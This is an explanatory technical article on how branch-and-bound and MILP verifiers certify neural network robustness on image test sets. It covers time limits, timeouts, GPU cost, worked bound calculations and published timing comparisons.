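# GPU time and time limits in certifying neural network test sets with branch-and-bound verifiers

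## What does it mean to certify a test set, and what happens when time runs out?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers apply it most often to image classifiers. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give a different answer, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Search programs known as attacks find many adversarial examples, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, determined the exact share of test images that a classifier of handwritten digits got wrong or could be made to get wrong under large perturbations. It was 48.98%, compared with the 39.22% found by a strong attack.

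To certify a test set, an evaluator runs a verifier on each image in a standard collection and reports the percentage of images for which it finds a proof. Some proofs take a fraction of a second, while others would take impractically long. Evaluators therefore set a time limit per image, and the published percentage depends partly on that limit.

### Local robustness

A classifier f turns an image x, which is a list of brightness values, into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The classifier is locally robust at x, for a perturbation radius ε, if

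argmax_i f_i(x′) = y for every x′ with max_j |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε,

where y is the prediction for x itself. All pixels may change at once, and the largest single change measures the size of the perturbation (mathematicians call this the ℓ∞ norm). Tjeng and colleagues also require the altered values to stay within the valid brightness range.

Image files usually record brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value move by up to two levels in either direction. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. Even counting only whole levels, there are up to 5^3072 altered images, too many to check one by one. A verifier therefore uses the worst-case margin, which is the smallest value of f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) over all allowed x′ and all rival classes i. If this margin is positive, the network is locally robust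 at x.

Some definitions of local robustness use the true label instead of the predicted class, including the one in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Under these definitions, a misclassified image fails automatically. The choice does not affect certified accuracy, because that measure only counts images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust.

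### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler over-approximation and computes a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that the property holds, but a negative bound is inconclusive because it may be loose. Suppose two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1, and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The margin is then always 0.5, so the property holds. Interval arithmetic, the bounding method that needs the least compute, tracks the range of each neuron separately and gets a lower bound of −0.5, so it cannot prove the property.

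An instance is one verification task, consisting of a network, an input with its allowed changes, and the property to prove. A complete verifier would decide every instance if it had unlimited time and memory. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into easier subproblems and bounds each in turn. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a verifier as a function that returns "robust", "counterexample" or "inconclusive", and defines a complete verifier as one that never returns "inconclusive".

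Complete verification can take a very long time. Most of the networks in question consist of ReLU neurons, which pass a positive input on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Fixing the on/off state of every neuron leaves a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known algorithm finds one in reasonable time on every large problem. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is the search for a counterexample. Wurm (2024) showed in *Robustness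 Verification in Neural Networks* that the opposite question, whether every allowed input keeps its label, is co-NP-complete.

These worst-case results do not predict how long a particular image will take. When Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons, it reached the 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of the images.

That network, like most in the literature on certified accuracy, was produced by certified training, which minimises a bound on the network's worst-case error. This makes later proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Three settings recur in this work because researchers want figures they can compare with earlier ones: CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) already reported results for CIFAR-10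 at 2/255. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) compared several years of methods at all three settings, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos followed the same protocol.

### Four outcomes for a test image

The evaluator first runs the network on the unaltered image. If the network misclassifies it, the evaluator excludes the image without running the verifier. Otherwise, the verifier may find a counterexample, which shows that the network is not locally robust at that image, or it may prove that the network is. If it does neither within the time limit, the image is counted as timed out. In practice, evaluators group these images with those on which the verifier crashes or runs out of memory. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, also treats these outcomes alike. *The 7th International Verification of Neural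 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules under which a timeout, a runtime error and an "unknown" all earn zero points.

A complete verifier would always reach an answer if it had enough time, but with a time limit it can return an inconclusive result. Tjeng and colleagues state that complete verifiers under a time limit behave like incomplete ones. However, the user of a complete verifier can settle more images by extending the limit, whereas an incomplete verifier that has computed a loose bound has nothing further to do.

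Certified accuracy counts only images that the verifier has proved robust, so an image that times out counts as not certified. It may still have no adversarial example. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) built instances with a separate analytic proof of robustness, and verifiers still timed out on some of them at 600 seconds.

A network can be much more robust than its certified accuracy suggests. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained one network architecture by several methods and tested each version on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Adversarial training, which shows the network images altered by an attack, produced a network that classified 88.67% of the unaltered images correctly and withstood a strong attack on 72.41%. The paper reports its certified accuracy as approximately zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images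 within 1,000 seconds each. The certified training method with the highest certified accuracy gave 78.82% on unaltered images, 67.69% under attack and 64.41% certified. The first network's near-zero result mostly reflects how hard it is to verify. Its true robustness is unknown, because ten images are a small sample and surviving an attack does not prove robustness.

Some researchers omit undecided cases from their robustness statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of the circuits inside networks, does this for any query that branch and bound doesn't settle within 45 seconds. Only 1% to 5% of the cases in its main results timed out, so omitting them has little effect there. On a test set with many timeouts, it would raise the reported percentage, because each omitted image shrinks the denominator.

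### Two formulas

Let N be the number of test images, misclassified ones included, and T the time limit. Write verified(T) for the number of images that the verifier proves robust within T, and timed out(T) for the number still undecided at T. Certified accuracy is verified(T)/N. The true robust accuracy, meaning the share of the N images that the network classifies correctly and on which it is in fact locally robust, satisfies

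verified(T)/N ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (verified(T) + timed out(T))/N.

The left side holds because every verified image is robust. The right side, the upper bound on robust accuracy, holds because misclassified images and those with a counterexample cannot count toward robust accuracy, which leaves only the timed-out images in doubt. The width of the interval is therefore timed out(T)/N. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of interval, from the verified share up to the share that survives attack. For one digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the interval ran from 69.19% to 85.64%; for several others, the two ends were equal.

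On the same machine, a longer limit can only move images out of the timed-out group, so the interval for a larger T lies inside the interval for a smaller one. All of this assumes that the verifier's answers are correct, but in the stress tests several verifiers reported counterexamples for instances that were provably robust. The interval also applies only to these N images, and how well they represent other images is a separate statistical question.

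The second formula gives the cost. If image i would need time t_i to reach a decision, the total running time is

total time(T) = Σ_i min(T, t_i),

with t_i close to zero for misclassified images. Each timed-out image contributes exactly T, however far it was from a decision, so together these images cost T × timed out(T). Running several images in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the total as it was.

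Images that time out can use nearly all of the GPU time. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. On 500 CIFAR-10 instances from the competition's Marabou benchmark, it solved 193 and used 51.73 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The 307 unsolved instances account for about 51.2 of those hours, while the solved ones took around ten seconds each on average. On a small digit classifier, the same verifier solved 979 of 980 instances in 1.26 GPU-hours.

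### An invented example

Take 100 test images and a limit of 300 seconds. The verifier runs on one GPU, one image after another, with the following results.

| Outcome | Images | Seconds per image | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 20 | about 0 | 0 |
| Counterexample found | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Proved robust quickly | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Proved robust after longer search | 10 | 48 | 480 |
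| Timed out | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| All images | 100 | | 3,600 |

Certified accuracy is 55%, and the true robust accuracy lies between 55% and 65%. The run takes one GPU-hour, and the verifier spends 83% of it on the ten images it leaves undecided. An evaluator who dropped those ten images would report 55 out of 90, or 61%.

If we lower the limit to 60 seconds, the verifier still decides every image it decided before, because the slowest of them takes 48 seconds. Certified accuracy and the interval stay the same, and the total time falls from 3,600 seconds to 1,200.

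The effect of raising the limit to 600 seconds is harder to predict because it depends on how long the ten undecided images would need. Suppose the verifier can prove three of them robust after 400 seconds each, while the other seven need more than 600. Certified accuracy rises to 58%, the interval narrows to between 58% and 65%, and the run takes 6,000 seconds. Of the 2,400 extra seconds, 300 go to completing the three new proofs and 2,100 to the seven images that remain undecided.

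## How does a branch-and-bound verifier spend its time on one image?

α,β-CROWN can settle an image in seconds or run until the time limit, depending on how many of its stages the image needs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. An attack searches for a counterexample, then bound propagation attempts a quick proof, and branch and bound runs only if both are inconclusive. The verifier stops at the first conclusive answer, and each stage can take far longer than the one before it.

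### Searching for a counterexample

The attack is usually projected gradient descent, which starts from a large batch of altered copies of the image. For each copy, it computes which pixel changes would reduce the margin fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and moves any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. If any copy's margin becomes negative, that copy is a counterexample and the verifier is finished with the image.

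The attack takes little computation. MN-BaB, the verifier introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), runs two versions of it against every rival class, each with five restarts of 50 steps. With ten classes, and so nine rivals, that makes 4,500 steps, many of which a GPU can run in parallel. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the verifier is done with that image. All the robust images remain, along with any non-robust ones that the attack missed.

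### Bounding the margin without splitting

The verifier next tries to prove that the margin is positive for all allowed images at once. It computes a range [l, u] for the input z of every ReLU neuron. If l is at least zero, the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Either way the neuron is linear over the whole range and causes no error. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

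αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin to the pixels. It replaces each unstable neuron with its lower line if the neuron's output raises the margin, and with its upper line if the output reduces it. This leaves a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. The verifier can easily minimize this function by setting each pixel separately to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. According to Li and colleagues, the whole pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

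The ranges [l, u] take more time to compute. The verifier can get them by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the network's output, but this requires computing two extra bounds per neuron, and networks can have thousands of neurons. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that this step can easily become the bottleneck, and that verifiers therefore tend to use methods that need little computation for it.

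If the first bound is negative, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise it. The slopes at every step give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any step without risking a false proof. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software has an interface to the verifier, lists 100 steps as the default.

### A proof by hand

Suppose that only one pixel may change, by x brightness levels, with x between −2 and 2. The network has two ReLU neurons and one rival class:

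a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), margin m = 1.25 − a + 2b.

The true minimum of m is 0.25, at x = 1, so the network is locally robust. The verifier has to prove this from bounds.

The input of a ranges from −2 to 2 and the input of b from −3 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. Since a reduces the margin, the verifier uses its upper line, a ≤ x/2 + 1. Since b raises the margin, it uses the lower line, b ≥ α(x − 1). Together these give

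m ≥ 0.25 − 2α + (2α − 0.5)x.

With α = 0, the right-hand side falls to −0.75 at x = 2. With α = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.25 everywhere. No other slope gives a higher bound, so bound propagation alone cannot prove the property. The error comes from neuron a. At x = 1 its true output is 1, but its upper line is at 1.5.

Branch and bound now splits the problem at neuron a.

- If x ≥ 0, then a = x exactly, and m ≥ 1.25 − x + 2α(x − 1). With α = 1/2 this equals 0.25 for every x.
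- If x < 0, then a = 0 exactly, and m ≥ 1.25 + 2α(x − 1). With α = 0 this equals 1.25.

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every allowed x, so the proof is complete after one split.

If the verifier splits at b instead of a, the case x ≥ 1 gives m ≥ −1.75 + 1.5x and the case x < 1 gives m ≥ 0.25 − 0.5x. Near x = 1 both fall to −0.25, the same bound as before the split. The verifier has doubled its work and must still split at a. To avoid poor choices like this, it uses a branching rule to estimate which split will raise the bound most.

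Because this example has only one pixel, it splits the pixel's range and the neuron's state at the same time. Li and colleagues describe a version of α,β-CROWN that splits the input region for control problems. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and Ferrari and colleagues note that splitting inputs is inefficient with so many. Verifiers for image classifiers split neurons instead.

### How β carries a split

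The verifier gets the bound of −0.25 for the case x ≥ 1 only if it uses that condition. Ordinary bound propagation minimizes −1.75 + 1.5x over the whole range from −2 to 2, which gives −4.75 at x = −2, a point outside the case. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), this happens because bound propagation treats each neuron independently and cannot pass the split conditions on. A linear programming solver can use the conditions, but it is slow.

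Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with Lagrange multipliers. In the case x ≥ 1, the quantity x − 1 is never negative, so subtracting β(x − 1) for some β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound or leave it alone:

m ≥ −1.75 + 1.5x − β(x − 1).

The new bound is therefore valid in this case even if the verifier minimises it over the whole range. With β = 1.5, the terms in x cancel, leaving −0.25. In a full network, each split neuron has its own multiplier β, which the verifier adjusts together with the slopes α. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed ranges [l, u], the best choice of α and β gives the same bound as a linear programming solver. They ran 20 adjustment steps per batch.

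The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. If it splits at both neurons, one of the four combinations requires x ≥ 1 and x < 0. In that case, a = 0 and b = x − 1, so m = 2x − 0.75. Without multipliers, the verifier computes a minimum of −4.75 and can never discard the case, even though no input satisfies both conditions. If the condition on a has the multiplier β and the condition on b has 2 + β, the bound becomes 1.25 + β. This grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier drops the case. For this reason, branch and bound is a complete verifier when bound propagation includes β, but not with plain bound propagation.

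### Why hard images stay

Only unstable neurons have two possible states, so k of them allow up to 2^k combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10^30 for 100. Branch and bound prunes most of these combinations. When the verifier proves a subproblem after d splits, it does not have to consider the 2^(k−d) combinations inside it. An image with 100 unstable neurons needs only 1,024 final subproblems if the verifier proves every branch after ten splits.

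A subproblem's bound is never looser than the bound of the problem it came from, but progress can still be very slow. Each split removes the error of one neuron, so if hundreds of neurons each contribute a little error, a single split hardly moves the bound. Ferrari and colleagues give this as the reason branch and bound becomes less effective on larger networks and on networks not trained for certification. An image is also hard to certify if its true margin is close to zero, because even a small remaining error then makes the bound negative.

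The total number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN left about half the images undecided on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLU neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons, trained to be easy to verify, it decided every image, taking about two seconds per image. That training lowered the network's accuracy to only 29%.

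Wang and colleagues compared the stages on the same 200 test images per network, so their results show at which stage images leave the verifier. The networks were adversarially trained, and the perturbation radius was 0.3 of the brightness range for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Certified by one pass of linear bounds | Certified with optimised α | Certified with branch and bound | Not broken by attack |
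|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 14.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, four in five of the certified images needed only the fastest bounds, which took 0.6 seconds on average, but on the digit network about four in five needed branch and bound. The difference between the last two columns represents images that ran out of time without a decision.

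A verifier certifies more images in its early stages when the network has had stronger adversarial training. Ferrari and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one with stronger adversarial training than the other. On the more strongly trained network, simple bounds certified 58% of the images and the full verifier certified 67%. On the other network, simple bounds certified 30% and the full verifier 55%.

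The verifier keeps looking for counterexamples during branch and bound. Wang and colleagues run the real network on the input where the linear bound is lowest, and the search ends if the true margin there is negative. According to Li and colleagues, counterexamples may be easier to find in smaller subproblems, so some images that survived the first attack fail at this stage. Wang and colleagues report that the verifier usually finishes or times out long before it has split every unstable neuron.

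### What the GPU contributes

α,β-CROWN keeps a list of undecided subproblems. In each round it takes a batch of n from the list, splits each into two, and computes all 2n bounds together. It discards the subproblems it has proved and returns the others to the list. The computation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well in bulk. Li and colleagues put the number of subproblems a GPU can process at once in the tens of thousands, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, in the hundreds of thousands at most.

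Wang and colleagues measured the gain from using a GPU by running the same algorithm on a GPU and on 16 CPU cores, with 100 instances for each of three small CIFAR-10 networks. On the network they call Base, the GPU explored about 1,760 branches per second and the CPU cores about 46, but the number of timeouts fell only from four to three. In the worst case, each further level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, so a 38-fold increase in speed lets the verifier search only about five more levels in the same time. The GPU was more useful on Deep, an easier network where an average instance needed only 41 branches. There, the GPU cut the average time from 44 seconds to under six, and no instance timed out on either hardware.

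Most developers now choose GPUs. Ladner and colleagues let each team in VNN-COMP 2026 pick from cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools in the results ran on a GPU machine, and the three that used only CPUs came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. The tools differ in many other ways, so the ranking does not show how much the hardware mattered.

Memory determines how large a batch can be. On one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for some small CIFAR-10 networks and 8 for a residual network. According to MathWorks, the default batch size in MATLAB's interface is 64.

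The slopes α take up much of this memory. Each neuron's range depends on the slopes of all the unstable neurons in earlier layers, and the tightest bounds require a separate set of slopes for each range. The number of slopes then grows with the square of the layer width. To save memory, Wang and colleagues let all the neurons in a layer share one set, which loosens the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two GPUs and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. This did not remove the main limit during branch and bound, which was the memory used by the slopes.

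Wang and colleagues also saved time by computing most ranges only once, before the first split. This loosened their bounds but let the verifier explore many more subproblems, and it worked better overall on most of their networks. Their algorithm stops if the list of undecided subproblems no longer fits in memory, so an image can end undecided before the time limit.

A search starts with one problem, and each round at most doubles the number of subproblems, so a batch of 1,024 takes at least ten rounds to fill. The GPU has spare capacity until then. An image that needs only a few splits benefits little from a large batch.

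**Start-up time.** Loading the software and the network takes time before verification begins. Ladner and colleagues measured this time by running each tool on trivial networks, and they adjusted the time limits to compensate. In a test-set run, an evaluator can load the network once and use it for every image, but a script that restarts the verifier for each image has to reload everything each time. Start-up time matters most for images that take only a second or two to decide.

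**Rival classes.** To prove local robustness, the verifier must show a positive margin over every rival class, which means nine margins on CIFAR-10 and 199 on TinyImageNet. It treats each margin as a separate problem. Quickly computed bounds may settle some of them, and the rest go to branch and bound. A counterexample for any one class ends the work on all of them. If the verifier finds none, a single unresolved class leaves the image undecided.

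### Mixed-integer programming

An alternative is to describe the whole problem exactly and give it to a general-purpose solver. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues works this way. For an unstable neuron with input z in the range [l, u] and output h, the encoding adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ u·s
- h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the first and last constraints force h = z, and the second requires z to be at least zero. If s = 0, the second and third force h = 0, and the first requires z to be at most zero. These are the two states of the ReLU. The rest of the network is already linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, with one yes/no variable per unstable neuron.

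A solver such as Gurobi typically begins by letting each s take any value between 0 and 1. Liao and colleagues show that the constraints then describe the triangle formed by the upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1. In the worked example, at x = 1, s = 0.75 allows neuron a to output 1.5, the same error as before. The solver then branches by setting an s to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in the other, which is the same kind of split that α,β-CROWN makes.

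A MILP solver differs from the verifier mainly in how it computes each bound. It solves a full linear program for each subproblem, mostly on CPUs. De Palma and colleagues designed a specialised method in 2021 that solves several hundred linear programs at once on a single GPU, but general-purpose solvers cannot exploit the structure of a neural network in the same way.

MILP works best on small networks. Ferrari and colleagues found that ERAN, which combines multi-neuron constraints with a partial MILP encoding, certified 47.2% of images on the smallest CIFAR-10 network they tested. At most 48.1% of the images could be robust, and the branch-and-bound tools certified between 45.8% and 46.3%. On larger networks, with hundreds of unstable neurons, the MILP solver has too many yes/no variables to finish in a reasonable time.

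Many tools therefore combine the two approaches. For small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on a MILP solver that computed tighter ranges [l, u], then started branch and bound on the GPU. The current α,β-CROWN also uses MILP for smaller networks, and it uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds. Liao and colleagues encode only a few important neurons exactly and approximate the others.

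### MN-BaB and constraints over several neurons

The linear relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it allows combinations of outputs that can never occur together. A constraint that involves several neurons can exclude some of these. In the worked example, every x between −2 and 2 satisfies

3a ≤ x + 2b + 2.

Replacing the upper line for a with this gives m ≥ 7/12 − x/3 + 4b/3. Since b ≥ (x − 1)/4, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25. This proves the property without any split.

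MN-BaB builds multi-neuron constraints into branch and bound. Each constraint gets a multiplier γ, which works like β, and the verifier optimises α, β and γ together on the GPU. For every subproblem, it first computes the ordinary linear bound and then the refined one.

The extra constraints make each bound slower to compute. On the less strongly trained of their two networks, Ferrari and colleagues measured an average of 0.4 seconds per image for simple bounds without splitting, and 13.2 seconds with the constraints. The share of images certified rose from 30% to 39%. With splitting, the constraints raised the certified share from 42% to 47% and reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. The average time fell only from 247 to 213 seconds, because each bound takes longer and because images that reach the 600-second limit dominate both averages.

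### Cost per subproblem and number of subproblems

The time for a hard image is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time to bound one. A tighter bounding method saves time if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time for each. Wang and colleagues collected results for several verifiers on the Base network with a limit of one hour. The three below use the same branching rule, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds. The last column is the average time divided by the average number of branches.

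| Bounding method | Average branches | Average seconds | Timed out | Seconds per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solver | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% | 2.3 |
| Tighter relaxation on a GPU | 12,005 | 382 | 7% | 0.03 |
| β-CROWN on a GPU | 509,609 | 226 | 6% | 0.0004 |

The linear programming solver spent about 5,000 times as long on each branch as β-CROWN did. It explored few branches partly because it was this slow and ran out of time on 36 of the 100 instances. The tighter GPU method explored about 42 times fewer branches than β-CROWN but spent about 72 times as long on each, and the two timed out almost equally often. The figures come from different machines, so small differences mean little.

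How much tighter bounds help depends on the network. In tests by Ferrari and colleagues, MN-BaB, which computes tighter bounds than β-CROWN, certified no more images than β-CROWN on the smallest CIFAR-10 network. On the more strongly trained residual network, both certified 67% of the images, but MN-BaB took 38 seconds per image on average, compared with 106 for β-CROWN. MN-BaB certified 55% on the less strongly trained one, compared with 52% for β-CROWN, and 23% on a deeper one, compared with 18%. The tests used only 100 images per residual network, so these gains amount to three and five images, but they fit the expectation that tighter bounds help most where a single split achieves little.

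*Fit-LRP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety properties of control systems. Its method computes the tightest possible final bound on a CPU, and on the hardest instances it can outperform the best GPU-based branch and bound because it needs to solve far fewer subproblems. This result may not apply to image classifiers, which have many more inputs than most control systems.

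## How long have published evaluations taken per image?

Published times for one image range from under a second to more than a day. Most papers give a single average per network, and that average depends on the time limit as well as on the verifier. If a share p of the instances times out at the limit T, and the verifier decides the rest in m seconds on average, then

mean time = p × T + (1 − p) × m.

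This is the earlier formula for total time, divided by the number of instances.

Timings from before 2025 are outdated as a guide to speed, because verifiers and hardware have both improved since. Some of the older papers are still useful because they show how the time is divided among individual images.

### Mixed-integer programming on CPUs

Tjeng and colleagues ran their MILP verifier on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with 10,000 test images. They used a virtual machine with eight CPU cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and no GPU, and stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds per image. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the leading complete verifier at the time, on the related task of finding the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

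The evaluation covered nine combinations of network and perturbation radius on MNIST. The verifier decided every image on five of them, with mean times between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image. At 3.5 seconds per image, a whole test set took about ten hours. The gap between the upper and lower bounds corresponds to one undecided image on a sixth combination and seven on a seventh. The last two combinations had 300 and 1,645 undecided images.

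The network with 1,645 timeouts has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and its mean time was 312 seconds per image. At that rate, 10,000 images take 868 hours, or 36 days on one such machine. The timeouts account for at least 548 of those hours. An incomplete verifier designed for that network's training method had already proved 372 of the images that timed out robust, so those images were hard only for the MILP solver.

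Tjeng and colleagues also counted the branches that the solver explored for each image. The table covers four of the networks, all at a radius of one tenth of the brightness range.

| Network and training | Mean branches | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,387 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 87 | 0 | 3 | 2,129 | 103,481 |
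| Small convolutional, adversarial | 750 | 0 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 50,360 |
| One hidden layer, certified | 4,641 | 39 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,887 |

On the two-layer network, at least half the images needed no branching and 95% needed three branches or fewer, but the hardest image needed more than 100,000. The mean of 87 is therefore far higher than the count for most images. In the last row, the percentiles cluster just below 30,000, probably because the solver could not explore many more branches than that in 1,200 seconds. Without a time limit, the maximum would be higher.

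When few images need branching, the verifier spends most of its time on other steps. For the network in the first row, it spent 3.44 seconds per image computing the range of each neuron's input and only 0.08 seconds solving the resulting program. The time per image on this network also depended on the solver. The mean was 3.5 seconds with the commercial solver Gurobi, 19 seconds with the open-source solver Cbc, and 36 seconds with GLPK, which is also open source. No image timed out with Gurobi, but almost 4% did with GLPK.

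### The same CIFAR-10 instances with a one-hour limit

Verifiers are easier to compare when they all attempt the same instances. For several years, many developers used a set called oval20, which has 100 instances for each of three networks, the Base and Deep networks described earlier and a third called Wide. Each instance has its own perturbation radius and a single rival class, so it is a smaller task than proving an image robust against all nine rival classes.

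*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collects published results on this set and adds those of its own verifier, GCP-CROWN. All the results use a one-hour limit and count a timeout as 3,600 seconds. The table shows a selection for the Base network. The last column is calculated from the two before it, using the formula above.

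| Verifier | Mean seconds | Timed out | Mean seconds on decided instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, a MILP solver adapted to networks | 2,850 | 68% | 1,255 |
| ERAN | 806 | 5% | 659 |
| BDD+, an early GPU method | 808 | 20% | 110 |
| MILP solver with ranges from α-CROWN | 336 | 3% | 235 |
| β-CROWN | 118 | 3% | 11 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 | 0% | 4 |

ERAN and BDD+ have almost the same mean time, but ERAN was slow on nearly every instance, while BDD+ spent 89% of its total time on 20 timeouts. ERAN decided 95 instances. BDD+ decided 80, taking under two minutes each on average. ERAN is the better choice if each instance can run for an hour, but BDD+ is probably better if the limit is a few minutes.

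A verifier can be slower on average but time out less often. On the Wide network, the MILP solver with α-CROWN's ranges averaged 204 seconds and decided all 100 instances, while β-CROWN averaged 78 seconds but left two undecided.

β-CROWN's 118 seconds is about half the 226 seconds given earlier for the same instances, because this version uses a better branching rule. It explored about 208,000 branches per instance on average, while GCP-CROWN explored about 2,600. GCP-CROWN runs the same kind of search on the GPU while a MILP solver on the CPU, with its own branching switched off, looks for cutting planes that the GPU search can use.

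β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds per instance and GCP-CROWN averaged 4, a 29-fold difference that comes mostly from three instances β-CROWN did not decide. Those three took 10,800 of its 11,823 seconds. On the 97 it decided, β-CROWN averaged 10.5 seconds, less than three times GCP-CROWN's average. GCP-CROWN's larger gain was that it decided those three instances. It finished all 300 instances on the three networks in about 1,100 seconds, and the slowest took a few minutes.

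Zhang and colleagues used a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Most of the other figures were measured on different machines in earlier papers, so differences of about a factor of two mean little.

The same paper has the longest times per image. On seven networks, most of them adversarially trained, with 200 images each, a verifier based on semidefinite programming needed more than 20 hours per image. Its bounds are tight, but each one takes a lot of computation. GCP-CROWN averaged between 6 and 58 seconds per image, with a limit of 200 seconds, and certified more images on every network.

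### The first 1,000 test images

The oval20 instances are a selection, so results on them do not give a certified accuracy. Ferrari and colleagues evaluated MN-BaB on the first 1,000 test images, using one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and 16 CPU cores. The table below covers four networks that are standard in this literature. Each verifier's column gives the percentage of images certified and the mean time per image. The time limits apply to MN-BaB.

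| Network | ReLU neurons | Time limit | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 360 s | 73.2%, 38 s | 71.6%, 46 s | 70.3%, 26 s | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 2,000 s | 78.6%, 6 s | 77.7%, 78 s | 77.2%, 46 s | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 360 s | 47.2%, 54 s | 46.3%, 18 s | 45.8%, 18 s | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 500 s | 48.2%, 128 s | 50.3%, 55 s | 51.5%, 37 s | 55.0% |

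On both MNIST networks, ERAN certified every image that could be robust. MN-BaB came out ahead only on the largest CIFAR-10 network.

The experimenters partly chose the mean times in this table. Ferrari and colleagues took β-CROWN's figures from its developers' tests, then set the limits for MN-BaB on these four networks so that its mean times would roughly match. The certified percentages are therefore more informative than the times.

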